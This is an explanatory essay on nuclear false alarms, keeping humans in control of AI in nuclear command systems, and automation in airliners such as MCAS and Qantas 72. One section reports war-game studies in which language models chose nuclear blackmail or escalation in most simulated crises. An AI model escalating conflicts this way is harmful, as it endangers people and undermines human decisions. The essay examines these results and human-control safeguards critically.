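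What would have happened next is disputed. Blair believed that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they had been told of an attack and had only minutes to decide. The timing supports his view, because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier and the leadership had worried for years about an American first strike.

Pavel Podvig, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, disagrees. "Nobody would've pressed the button," he said in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025). He said the computer's alert went up the chain automatically and several command centres stood above Petrov's, so Petrov could neither order nor prevent a launch. If the leaders had believed the warning, they would first have issued a preliminary command, which only made it possible to send a launch order. They would have sent the order itself after nuclear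 weapons had exploded on Soviet soil.

The evidence on procedure better supports Podvig's reading. Chatham House also describes the Soviet posture as waiting until an attack was under way, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that the alarm "could very easily" have led to nuclear war. But we can't infer from procedure how frightened leaders would have behaved, and a preliminary command would have removed one of the barriers to a launch. Podvig himself praises Petrov's courage in contradicting a computer system that the Soviet military was very proud of. Petrov certainly gave his superiors a reason to doubt the alarm.

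### A submarine and a research rocket

Explosions, rather than a computer warning, may have brought a Soviet submarine close to firing a nuclear torpedo in 1962. On 27 October, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to make the submarine, B-59, surface. Its crew had lost contact with Moscow. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, recalled decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. By Orlov's account, Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, helped calm Savitsky down.

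Other Soviet submariners have doubted that Savitsky gave that order. In his own account, Arkhipov placed the danger later, after the submarine surfaced and American aircraft flew low and fired nearby. In popular versions, three officers had to agree before anyone could fire the torpedo and only Arkhipov refused, but it is unclear what rule applied on board.

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar correctly detected a rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. On radar it resembled an American submarine-launched missile, and the operators at a station in the Russian Arctic reported it as one. A month earlier, Norway had written to neighbouring countries, including Russia, about the planned launch. By one account the Russian foreign ministry failed to pass the letter to the military, and by another the letter was lost in the post.

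Several scholars say that President Boris Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase open within minutes. But Chatham House reports another version in which officials staged the scene the next day to show that the forces were ready. Few documents are available to settle the matter. Relations with the United States were fairly good, which gave the Russians less reason to expect an attack. The case is weak evidence that Russia came near to launching, but it shows that better sensors would not have prevented the mistake, because what the operators needed was the letter.

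### How likely is an alarm to be real?

Officers had good reason to distrust a single warning, because false alarms were probably much more common than attacks. Suppose that a real attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year and would always trigger an alarm, and that a serious false alarm comes about once a year. Only about one alarm in 1,000 would then be real. These figures are illustrative. Nobody knows the true chance of an attack, but the false alarm rate is of the right order of magnitude. Hart and Goldwater's list for 1979 and 1980 includes three threat assessment conferences that began with false data, and Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, records another caused by a computer mistake at a radar.

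Over 1,000 years, these assumptions would give about 1,000 false alarms and one real one, so the odds that an alarm is real are about 1 to 1,000.

If a second, independent sensor always detects a real attack and wrongly confirms a false alarm 1 time in 1,000, it will confirm the one real attack and about one of the 1,000 false alarms. When both sensors report an attack, the odds that it is real are about even. A president who launched whenever two sensors this accurate agreed would start a nuclear war by mistake about half the time. If a third independent sensor of the same quality also agreed, the odds would rise to about 1,000 to 1.

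When a second sensor doesn't confirm an alarm, that is also strong evidence that the alarm is false. If the second sensor would miss only 1 in 100 real attacks, its failure to detect one lowers the odds of a real attack from 1:1,000 to about 1:100,000. Officers had roughly this kind of evidence during the false alarm of June 1980.

The calculation fails if one fault can affect both sensors, or the equipment that carries their reports. Suppose that 1 false alarm in 10 has such a cause. About 100 of the 1,000 false alarms will then appear confirmed, and the odds of a real attack when both sensors agree will be about 1 to 100 instead of even. In November 1979 several command centres saw the same false attack because one computer system was feeding them all. Petrov's other satellites agreed with the first, but they used the same kind of sensor, so sunlight could cause the same false reading.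 American designers tried to avoid this problem by combining satellites, which detect heat, with radars, which track the missile itself.

The result also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. If officers in a crisis think there is a 1 in 10 chance of an attack that year, a single alarm puts the odds of an attack at 1 to 10, and independent confirmation raises them to 100 to 1. A frightened officer would therefore be convinced by the same readings that leave a calm one undecided. This is why Wright thinks it mattered that tensions were fairly low in November 1979, the month before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

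### Sensors, time and disbelief

Independent sensors provided the clearest protection in the American cases. In 1979 and 1980, officers could check the warnings on their screens against satellites and radars that showed nothing. Having time to wait also helped, especially in October 1979, when the duty officer saw the predicted time of impact pass. A president with six minutes to decide would be less able to wait.

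The value of disbelief is harder to judge, because a sceptical officer could also dismiss a real attack. Petrov reasoned sensibly that nobody would start a war with five missiles, but the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a small first strike. The evidence from the American alarms is better, because the officers had readings that contradicted the warning as well as a belief about what an enemy would do.

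Chatham House describes a case in which an officer may have made a good decision because he lacked information. In November 1983, the Soviet Union raised the readiness of some of its forces during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence chief in Europe, noticed unusual activity but advised against raising the American alert. American warning systems had not shown him how large the Soviet alert was. He later wrote that he was "uncertain what advice I would have given" if he had known.

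Procedures helped people act quickly, but they also kept people acting on warnings they no longer believed. The bomber crews of 6 June are the clearest example. The duty officer of October 1979 avoided a bigger alert by not following his procedure. Defence officials could reply that starting engines did little harm and could be reversed, and that a controller who stopped to think might lose the bombers. This is a good argument as long as the other side doesn't notice the alert. When reporters asked in 1980 whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and respond with their own, a Pentagon official said only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good.

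The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, thinks officials drew too much comfort from these episodes. Officers might have launched bombers if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests, or if relations had been worse. Such a coincidence was plausible. In March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, a Soviet submarine exercise had led to a threat assessment conference because one of the missiles appeared to be on a threatening course.

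Having people at every step does not guarantee that someone will catch a mistake. When a South Korean airliner strayed over Soviet territory on 1 September 1983, ground controllers mistook it for an American spy plane. The fighter pilot behind the airliner reported flashing lights, which might have raised doubts, but nobody on the ground acted on his report. He was ordered to fire and shot the airliner down, killing all 269 people on board.

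### The missing failures

No false alarm has led to a nuclear war, so historians cannot compare officers who stopped a mistaken launch with officers who failed to. Even a dangerous system can look safe over a few cases. If each of five incidents had a 1 in 10 chance of ending in a nuclear launch, there would still be a 59 per cent chance that none of them would.

The record has other gaps. The public learned of Petrov's alarm only in the 1990s because the Soviet Union had kept it secret. NORAD did not count its computer errors before June 1980, so errors that lasted a few seconds and alarmed nobody may have gone unrecorded. That would make false data look rarer than it was and officers look worse at spotting it. Secrecy about serious incidents would make officers look better at spotting false data than they were.

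Researchers can partly get around the problem by asking what else would have had to go wrong before a nuclear weapon was used. On 3 June 1980, officers would have had to ignore the satellites and radars, convene a missile attack conference and convince the president. After Petrov's alarm, several levels of command would have had to accept the warning and, if Podvig is right, the leadership would still have waited for explosions. On B-59, if Orlov remembered correctly, the officers' ability to calm their captain may have been almost all that prevented a nuclear shot.

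## How far may computers go in nuclear decisions?

The officers who doubted the alarms of 1979 and 1980 already relied on computers to gather the data and count the supposed missiles. Governments now have to decide whether newer software should also interpret the data and suggest a response. Much of that software uses machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote.

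Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the system of sensors, computers, links and people that carries warnings up to leaders and orders down to forces. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) lists its five functions, taken from American policy: detecting and characterising an attack, planning, connecting the president to advisers, passing on the president's orders, and directing the forces. Many American components still use analog technology, and the military is only now replacing them with digital ones.

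### From sensor to launch order

Detection is the most automated of the five. Computers turn satellite readings into a count and a track before an officer sees anything. Machine learning could combine readings from different kinds of sensors and filter out objects that only look like missiles, such as the falling rocket body that alarmed American officers in October 1979.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 meeting at which more than 60 specialists identified eight possible uses of AI in the nuclear enterprise. AI could help with early warning, advise the president during the emergency conference, draft and check war plans, and reroute messages when an attack cuts some of the links. It could also help with weapons research, maintenance, and the training and supply of the forces. The eighth use is directing the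 forces, which could go as far as software that launches missiles by itself. The participants thought research was one of the less risky uses, but saw extreme risks in using AI to support decisions.

It is hard to establish how much of this already exists. The participants said some NC3 components already included AI, but the summary doesn't identify them. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* mentions American neural networks that model conflicts and protect nuclear sites from cyberattack, but it doesn't name any programme either.

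Outsiders can't check most accounts of particular systems, but there is better evidence of what American commanders intend. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting" it in the nuclear systems, which suggests that most of the work was still to come. In the same statement, which Hays quotes, Cotton said that AI would remain subordinate to human authority.

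If a program drafted the options, the president would still choose, but from the program's list. That corresponds to levels 2 to 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Human planners already narrow the choice this way when they prepare the "football", but they do it in peacetime, and military lawyers approve the plans in advance. A program that wrote new options during an attack would leave almost no time for anyone to check them.

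The specialists also worried about "function creep", in which a tool is gradually used for more sensitive work than its designers intended. A program might at first remove duplicate tracks from a radar display, for example, and later also rank the remaining tracks by how threatening they look. After a few years, officers might be treating the ranking as a judgement about whether an attack was under way, although nobody had decided that it should be used that way.

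### What governments have promised

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects statements from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea. The statements sound alike but cover different stages of nuclear decision-making.

| Statement | Main wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | Human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | The information behind the decision, and carrying it out |
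| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| US Congress, Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Carrying out the decision |
| United States, May 2026 | A human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | The information behind the decision, and carrying it out |
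| Russia, 2026 | Human judgment plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Nuclear weapons in general, with no particular step named |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions |

Suppose a program reads all the sensors and reports an attack with 98 per cent confidence, nobody checks its work, and the president orders a launch. This is compatible with the Biden–Xi statement, because a human made the decision, and with the wording of Section 1638 in the table, as long as crews turn the keys. But it would break the 2022 promise, because judging whether an attack is real is surely an action critical to informing the decision.

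If the president decided on good information, but software sent the order and fired the missiles without a crew, the Biden–Xi statement would still allow it. Congress wrote Section 1638 to oppose this kind of automation, and also said that AI should not compromise the checks that show an order is genuine. But the section is only a statement of policy about what AI "should not" do.

In 2022 the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration's report of May 2026 drops the quoted words and adds "in all cases". The new text could be stricter, since nobody can avoid it by calling an action non-critical. It could also be looser, because one person somewhere in the process of informing the president might be enough to satisfy it.

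India's later statement is narrower than the one in the table. Its delegate told a UN committee in October 2026 that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions", but he endorsed the principle that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

None of these governments has explained how anyone could tell whether it is keeping its promise. The Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that the nuclear-armed states had no agreed definitions and were not discussing how to enforce the principle. Russia has opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the term has no clear legal definition. The criticism is fair, but Russia's own phrase, "decisive role", is no clearer.

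### The votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly made its first attempt to address the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications systems by adopting a resolution on them, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demanded that humans keep control and oversight of these systems until nuclear weapons are gone. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which the systems would not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

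The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singapore institute RSIS, records that every nuclear weapons state abstained or voted against, so China didn't support the resolution either.

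Britain, France and the United States opposed the resolution even though its demand was close to their own promise of 2022. The resolution goes further than the promise in one respect, because it covers all of NC3, including routine parts that might never affect a decision. The American objection to a companion resolution on military AI was also about who makes the rules. The US delegation said that text could lead to a "global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reported that in October 2026 American diplomats again said the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence", the Trump administration's usual word for AI. The votes therefore show that these governments won't let other countries define what they have promised, and are poor evidence that the governments want to automate a launch.

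The Indian news outlet ETV Bharat reported in December 2026 that 75 states at a conference on the treaty that bans nuclear weapons had called for full human control. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away.

### The American–Chinese dialogue

The Biden–Xi statement did not immediately lead to negotiations. BusinessLive's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reported that it was unclear whether further talks would follow. In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

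The United States and China announced more at a summit in September. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) compares the two official accounts. The Chinese account included the principle that "AI must be kept under human control". In the American account, the two countries promised to exchange views by November and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Neither arrangement came with any means of enforcement or verification.

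In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aims of the dialogue included warning each other of incidents, comparing ways to test advanced models and "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He did not mention nuclear weapons. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That would cover a nuclear launch, but the agreement appeared in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

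The leaders of the United States, China and Russia signed a joint declaration that day. Pravda.Ru, citing the South China Morning Post, had reported that the three countries were seeking a pledge on human control of nuclear decisions. The declaration promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but doesn't mention AI (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). It set no date for the talks (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

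Unofficial proposals are much more specific. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University suggests banning AI from deciding on nuclear use and from attacking nuclear command systems on its own. He also wants the US and China to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they can't use the same words to excuse different amounts of automation. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, would let only humans start a cyberattack on the other side's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). An attack started by a program in error could look like the start of a nuclear war, and the country attacked might have minutes to decide whether it was. Neither government has endorsed the proposals.

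### The Soviet dead hand

The Soviet Union went further towards an automatic launch than any of these governments now says it would. Its Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed the leadership. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, explain that if the system detected a nuclear attack on Soviet territory and got no answer from the high command, it would pass launch authority to a lower-ranking officer at the controls.

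According to the usual account, which relies heavily on the memories of Soviet veterans, the leadership had to switch the system on during a crisis. Sensors checked for the flash, shock and radiation of nuclear explosions, while a small crew waited in a deep bunker. If the crew gave the order, special rockets would fly across the country and transmit launch commands to the missiles below.

By this account, Perimeter kept a human in the loop, because nothing would launch unless the crew acted, but it automated the transfer of authority. It resembled Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders, or the sealed letters on British submarines, except that a machine determined when they should take effect.

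One advantage of the design over launch on warning was that it required explosions on Soviet soil. Sunlight on a satellite's sensor, which caused Petrov's alarm, would not have been enough to set it off. Leaders who trusted Perimeter could wait to see whether a warning was true. But the human check at the end was probably weaker than it sounds. The crew would have been cut off from their commanders, with a machine signalling that the country was under nuclear attack, and would have had little information to judge by if they suspected a fault.

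Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American writers on deterrence, want the United States to build its own dead hand. They argue that faster and stealthier missiles could leave a president too little time to respond, which might tempt an enemy to strike Washington first. They propose a system that uses AI to detect an attack and carry out responses the president has chosen in advance. They could say that a human would still decide, but earlier and more calmly than in a six-minute conference.

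But a president who decides in advance can't take account of anything that happens on the day, including doubts about the data. A well-designed system would check a warning against the radars, as officers did in November 1979, but it would reliably catch only the faults its designers had foreseen.

American submarines also weaken the case for an automatic system, because those at sea could still retaliate. An attack on Washington might destroy the president's link to them, but better communications would address that. So would delegating authority to a human commander, though delegation has the dangers that led presidents to give it up. Current policy rules out an automatic system anyway, because the American statement of May 2026 requires a human in the loop for executing the president's decisions.

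### Automation as a threat

Lowther and McGiffin want a dead hand for defence. Schwartz and Horowitz worry that a government could use one to get away with an invasion. A threat of nuclear war over a limited conflict is normally hard to believe, because carrying it out would bring nuclear retaliation, so the other side can expect the leader to back down. The threat becomes easier to believe if the leader has handed the launch to a machine and can't back down, or can claim that he can't.

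To test this, Schwartz and Horowitz ran a survey experiment on British members of parliament and the general public. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening nuclear attack on NATO countries, including Britain, if they came to Estonia's aid. When Russia automated the threat, respondents found it more credible and were more willing to back down.

Including members of parliament makes the result more persuasive than a poll of the public alone, since some of them might advise or join a government in a real crisis. But survey respondents can defy the threat without risking a nuclear attack. They also read in the scenario that the system was automated, whereas a real government would have to wonder whether the system existed and whether Moscow had kept a hidden way to switch it off. Other countries can count missile silos by satellite, but they can't inspect software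 that way. The experiment therefore supports the claim that automation makes a threat more frightening if people believe the automation is real, but it doesn't show how a government could convince its enemies of that.

Given this result, the pledges also serve a purpose beyond preventing accidents, because even the narrowest promise to keep the decision in human hands rules out this kind of threat. Unfortunately, a government that wanted to make the threat would gain most by breaking the promise publicly.

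### Language models in war games

Researchers have also put language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary countries. Typically they describe a crisis, give the model a list of actions from negotiation to nuclear attack, and ask it to choose. They then work out the consequences and repeat this for several rounds.

In a recent King's College London study, advanced models resorted to nuclear blackmail or escalation in 95 per cent of the simulated crises, according to a second-hand report by Pravda.Ru. That category would include a model that makes a nuclear threat and then settles, as well as one that destroys a city, so the figure doesn't show how often the models would have started a nuclear war.

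Games like these can't show what would happen in a real crisis. The model faces no consequences, and it may respond as if the exercise were a story in which something dramatic ought to happen. The researchers decide which actions to offer, and a longer list of peaceful ones might produce a calmer game. Human players also take risks in exercises that they might avoid in office, so a fair comparison between models and people requires both to play the same scenario under the same rules.

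The games are better at revealing faults in a possible adviser. If a model recommends escalation much more often when someone rewords the same facts, or recommends a strike whenever it has a deadline, there is good reason to keep it away from the president's conference, whatever a real president would have done with its advice. Even then, the games are limited, because no nuclear-armed state has announced that it will let a chatbot choose, and how people behave after reading its advice matters more. The Federation of American Scientists' participants therefore wanted to test humans and AI together in realistic conditions.

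### What can the human still check?

Critics of the pledges say that a person who sees only a machine's conclusions has little control. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls questions of human control "insufficient" for this reason. Its author, Isabelle Williams, asks what control means if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments, or if AI has sped up events so much that only AI can keep up. She points out that militaries already use AI in intelligence analysis and targeting, which can shape how leaders see a crisis long before anyone mentions a launch.

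Defenders of better processing reply that it would give people more time to think. In Blair's timeline, early-warning teams have about three minutes to assess an attack and the president has about seven to decide. If software made the assessment instantly and perfectly, the president would have about ten minutes. That would be a considerable improvement, but faster assessment could add no more than that, and officials might use the saved minutes to launch sooner instead of giving them to the president. One participant in the Federation's meeting argued that delay itself can calm a crisis, because diplomats and other human channels work slowly.

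Better filtering would also help, but less than it might seem. The previous section's example had about 1,000 false alarms for every real attack. If software removed nine in ten false alarms and never missed a real attack, about 100 false alarms would still remain for each attack. Officers would see false alarms less often and might be more likely to believe the next one.

Combining the sensors' data could do real harm. In the same example, when two independent sensors both reported an attack, there was about a 50% chance that the attack was real. If one fault in ten affected both sensors, that chance fell to about 1 in 100. A program that merges satellite and radar data can introduce a shared fault of this kind, and its single confidence score would hide the sort of disagreement that protected the Americans in June 1980. Officers who doubted their screens then could telephone NORAD and ask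 what the sensors showed.

Petrov rejected a computer's assessment, but his example does not fully answer the critics, because he knew that computer from having debugged it. A president would not have that experience, and perhaps nobody would have it with a program that had learned its own patterns from data.

The critics are right about a system in which one program interprets the sensor data and everyone else sees only its output. Their case is weaker if officers can still see the separate readings and have time to compare them. Automation can also help without judging the threat. Software that matched radar tracks against announced rocket launches might have found the letter that Russia's radar operators needed in 1995, while leaving them to judge the threat.

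### Reviews, barriers and tests

Williams's main proposal is a new round of fail-safe reviews. In these regular, independent examinations of nuclear weapons and the systems around them, reviewers look for ways that an accident, a mistake or an unauthorised person could lead to a weapon's use. She argues that earlier reviewers could assume that equipment behaved largely as designed, that people could test it adequately, and that human judgement remained central. AI could undermine all three assumptions, so reviewers would need to find out where the software is and who relies on it.

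The Federation's report recommends separate tests for each use, covering false alarms, deliberate attempts to fool the software and changes in its performance over time. A good score on one task would not count as evidence for another, because AI models can do one task very well and another unexpectedly badly. To prevent function creep, any tool that moved from supporting decisions towards making them would need a new review, new tests and new permission. Ankit Panda, who wrote a background paper for the meeting, would also extend the vetting of nuclear personnel, because some people have reportedly changed their behaviour after interacting with AI systems.

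Engineers can enforce some limits physically. Pravda.Ru describes proposals to separate launch equipment from any network that runs analytical AI, and to pass intelligence to command centres through one-way links with a human operator at each. A one-way link would stop the analytical software from reaching the launch controls, but a false assessment could still pass through it to the president.

A fail-safe review could catch that kind of error if the reviewers have enough access and independence to trace an assessment back to the sensors. Foreign governments would have to take the results largely on trust, since no country will show a rival how its warning system can fail. Rival countries could still agree on how to respond when something goes wrong. Sisson says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that news of any AI incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach the leaders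 of both countries.

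## Who has the last word in an airliner, pilot or computer?

Since the Airbus A320 entered service in 1988, some airliners have carried software that can reduce a pilot's command before the aircraft carries it out. Legally, the captain still has the last word. The American regulation *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (eCFR) makes the captain directly responsible for the aircraft and "the final authority" on its operation. In an emergency, the captain may break the ordinary rules of flight as far as the emergency requires. Another rule, for airlines, gives captains "full control and authority" over the rest of the crew (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013).

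These rules settle disputes between people. A captain can overrule a co-pilot or, in an emergency, an air traffic controller. But the rules don't require an aircraft to carry out every command the captain gives, and regulators have certified many aircraft that block some commands.

### From the stick to the tail

In older airliners, cables connect the pilot's control column to the tail, usually with hydraulic power to help move the control surfaces. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the column sends an electrical signal to a computer, which works out how far to move them.

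When the pilot of an A320 pulls back on the sidestick, a small lever beside the seat, the signal goes to an elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which controls pitch and roll, as Runway Girl Network explains. The aircraft has two ELACs, and one can take over from the other. In normal flight, the computer treats the stick's position as a request for a certain load factor, not as an angle for the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail. Load factor is the force pressing people into their seats, measured in multiples of gravity (g).

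The computer compares this request with the aircraft's speed, attitude and current load factor, and calculates how far the elevators should move. It also applies the limits, so if the pilot asks for more than 2.5 g with the flaps retracted, the computer commands only 2.5 g. An electrical signal then opens a valve in the tail, hydraulic pressure moves the elevators, and the nose rises. Sensors measure the result, and the computer corrects the elevators many times a second.

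The most important limit is on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. An A320 pilot who holds the stick fully back gets the largest angle the software allows, a little below the stall. Other limits stop the pilot from banking more than 67 degrees or pitching the nose up more than 30. Together these limits make up flight envelope protection.

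### Hard limits and soft limits

Airbus uses hard limits, which the pilot cannot exceed while the system is working normally. Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners, the 777 and 787, have soft limits, which the pilot can exceed by using more force on the controls. As a 777 approaches a stall, the column becomes harder to pull, and if the pilot banks beyond about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back towards level. The pilot can also use a guarded switch to disconnect the flight computers that provide these protections.

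The main argument for hard limits is that a frightened pilot can use all of the aircraft's performance without having to judge where it ends. If a mountain appears ahead, an Airbus pilot can pull the stick all the way back, while a pilot without that protection has to pull hard enough to clear the mountain without stalling the wing.

The argument for soft limits is that designers can't foresee every emergency. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 rolled over and dived towards the Pacific after an engine lost power. The crew pulled about 5 g to recover, damaging the aircraft but saving everyone on board. A hard 2.5 g limit might have made that recovery impossible, though a limit on bank angle might have prevented the dive.

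The ditching of an A320 in the Hudson River in 2009 partly supports both arguments. The aircraft had lost both engines, and Captain Chesley Sullenberger had the stick fully back just before it hit the water. The software's protections kept the slow aircraft from stalling, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that they had also held the nose lower than he was commanding.

The two manufacturers also handle disagreements between pilots differently. Boeing links the two columns, so each pilot can feel what the other is doing. The two sticks in an A320 move independently, and if both pilots use them at once, the computers add the commands together. Either pilot can hold down a button to cut out the other stick.

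### When the protections fall away

Airbus's computers enforce hard limits only while they have usable measurements. An A320 has three units that measure speed, altitude and angle of attack, and the computers can discard one that disagrees with the other two. If too many measurements are missing or contradictory, the controls switch from "normal law" to "alternate law", in which the pilot can stall the aircraft. After further failures they may switch to "direct law", in which the position of the stick sets the position of the control surfaces.

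This makes sense, because a limit based on a false measurement could be more dangerous than no limit. But it gives pilots the most authority when they have the least reliable information. This happened in 2009, when ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France 447, an Airbus A330, and the crew stalled the plane.

The computers may also fail to detect which measurements are wrong. In November 2008, an A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. Water had got into two of its three angle-of-attack sensors during cleaning and frozen in flight, so both were stuck at about the same angle. The crew slowed down to demonstrate the stall protection, but it didn't work. As with missile-warning sensors, agreement between two readings is weak evidence if one fault can affect both.

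### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, a protection system on a Qantas A330 activated when nothing was wrong with the flight. The plane was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending intermittent false readings. Two minutes later, the flight computers responded to false angle-of-attack data by pitching the nose down, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were hurt.

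The captain pulled back on his stick, but at first it seemed to have no effect. FlightGlobal reported that the nose-down command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. A milder pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later.

The ATSB had found earlier in its investigation that the other two air data units were working correctly, so the computers had enough good data to reject the bad, but their filtering method had a gap. When one reading suddenly jumped, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds before returning to live data. A brief spike would normally be over by then. On this flight, a second spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, and the computers accepted it as real. flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*, a blog post that quotes the investigators, identifies this spacing as the case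 the program could not handle.

Australian Aviation reports that it was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340, and that Airbus redesigned the program. Investigators never established what made the unit produce the spikes. One failure in that many hours is a very good record, but the crew could do little about it because the fault was in the software that interpreted their commands.

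### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX could override its software, but two crews failed to do so in time. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX still move the elevators through cables and hydraulics, not through fly-by-wire computers as on an Airbus. But the MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which made the control column feel too light as the aircraft approached a stall. Boeing added a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to correct this. If the angle of attack got too high with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the whole horizontal tail to push the nose down.

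MCAS took the angle of attack from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. It could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. A pilot could reverse the movement with a thumb switch on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS moved the tail again. Pulling back on the column stopped some other automatic nose-down trim, but not MCAS. Pilots could stop MCAS with two switches between their seats, which cut off electric power to the tail.

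On Lion Air 610, a replacement sensor read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. A stall warning began shaking the captain's column at take-off, and his airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the co-pilot's. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the co-pilot, who used less nose-up trim, and the aircraft dived into the sea. The previous evening, another crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, had faced the same fault on the same aircraft. They turned off the two switches and landed safely, but their maintenance log entry left out much of what had happened.

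None of these pilots knew that MCAS existed. Boeing had left it out of the manual with the agreement of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and prosecutors later charged the company with conspiracy over what it had told the regulator.

The Ethiopian crew knew more, because Boeing had told airlines after the first crash how to stop unwanted movement of the tail. They used the two switches to cut the electric power that moved it. But the engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail stopped them from moving it back with the manual wheel. They appear to have switched the electric power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off.

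Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the single sensor, the missing information about MCAS, the faulty repair and poor coordination in the cockpit. They also criticised Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react. Boeing had expected a crew to recognise and counter an unwanted MCAS movement within about four seconds, in line with FAA guidance. It therefore rated the failure in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", which allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor.

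The NTSB found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the tail movement alone, without the stall warning and conflicting instrument readings that the same faulty sensor would cause. A congressional committee later reported that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic.

Both crews made mistakes, and some people put more of the blame on them. American and French investigators complained that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew's performance, including their failure to reduce power. But Boeing had treated a fast response from pilots as a safety feature, so it needed evidence that ordinary crews could respond that quickly with several alarms going off.

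Before the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and stay off if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. It now acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and pilots can always counter it by pulling on the column.

### The A320 recall of 2025

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down in smooth air at 35,000 feet. The plane lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that republishes National Transportation Safety Board records. The crew diverted to Tampa.

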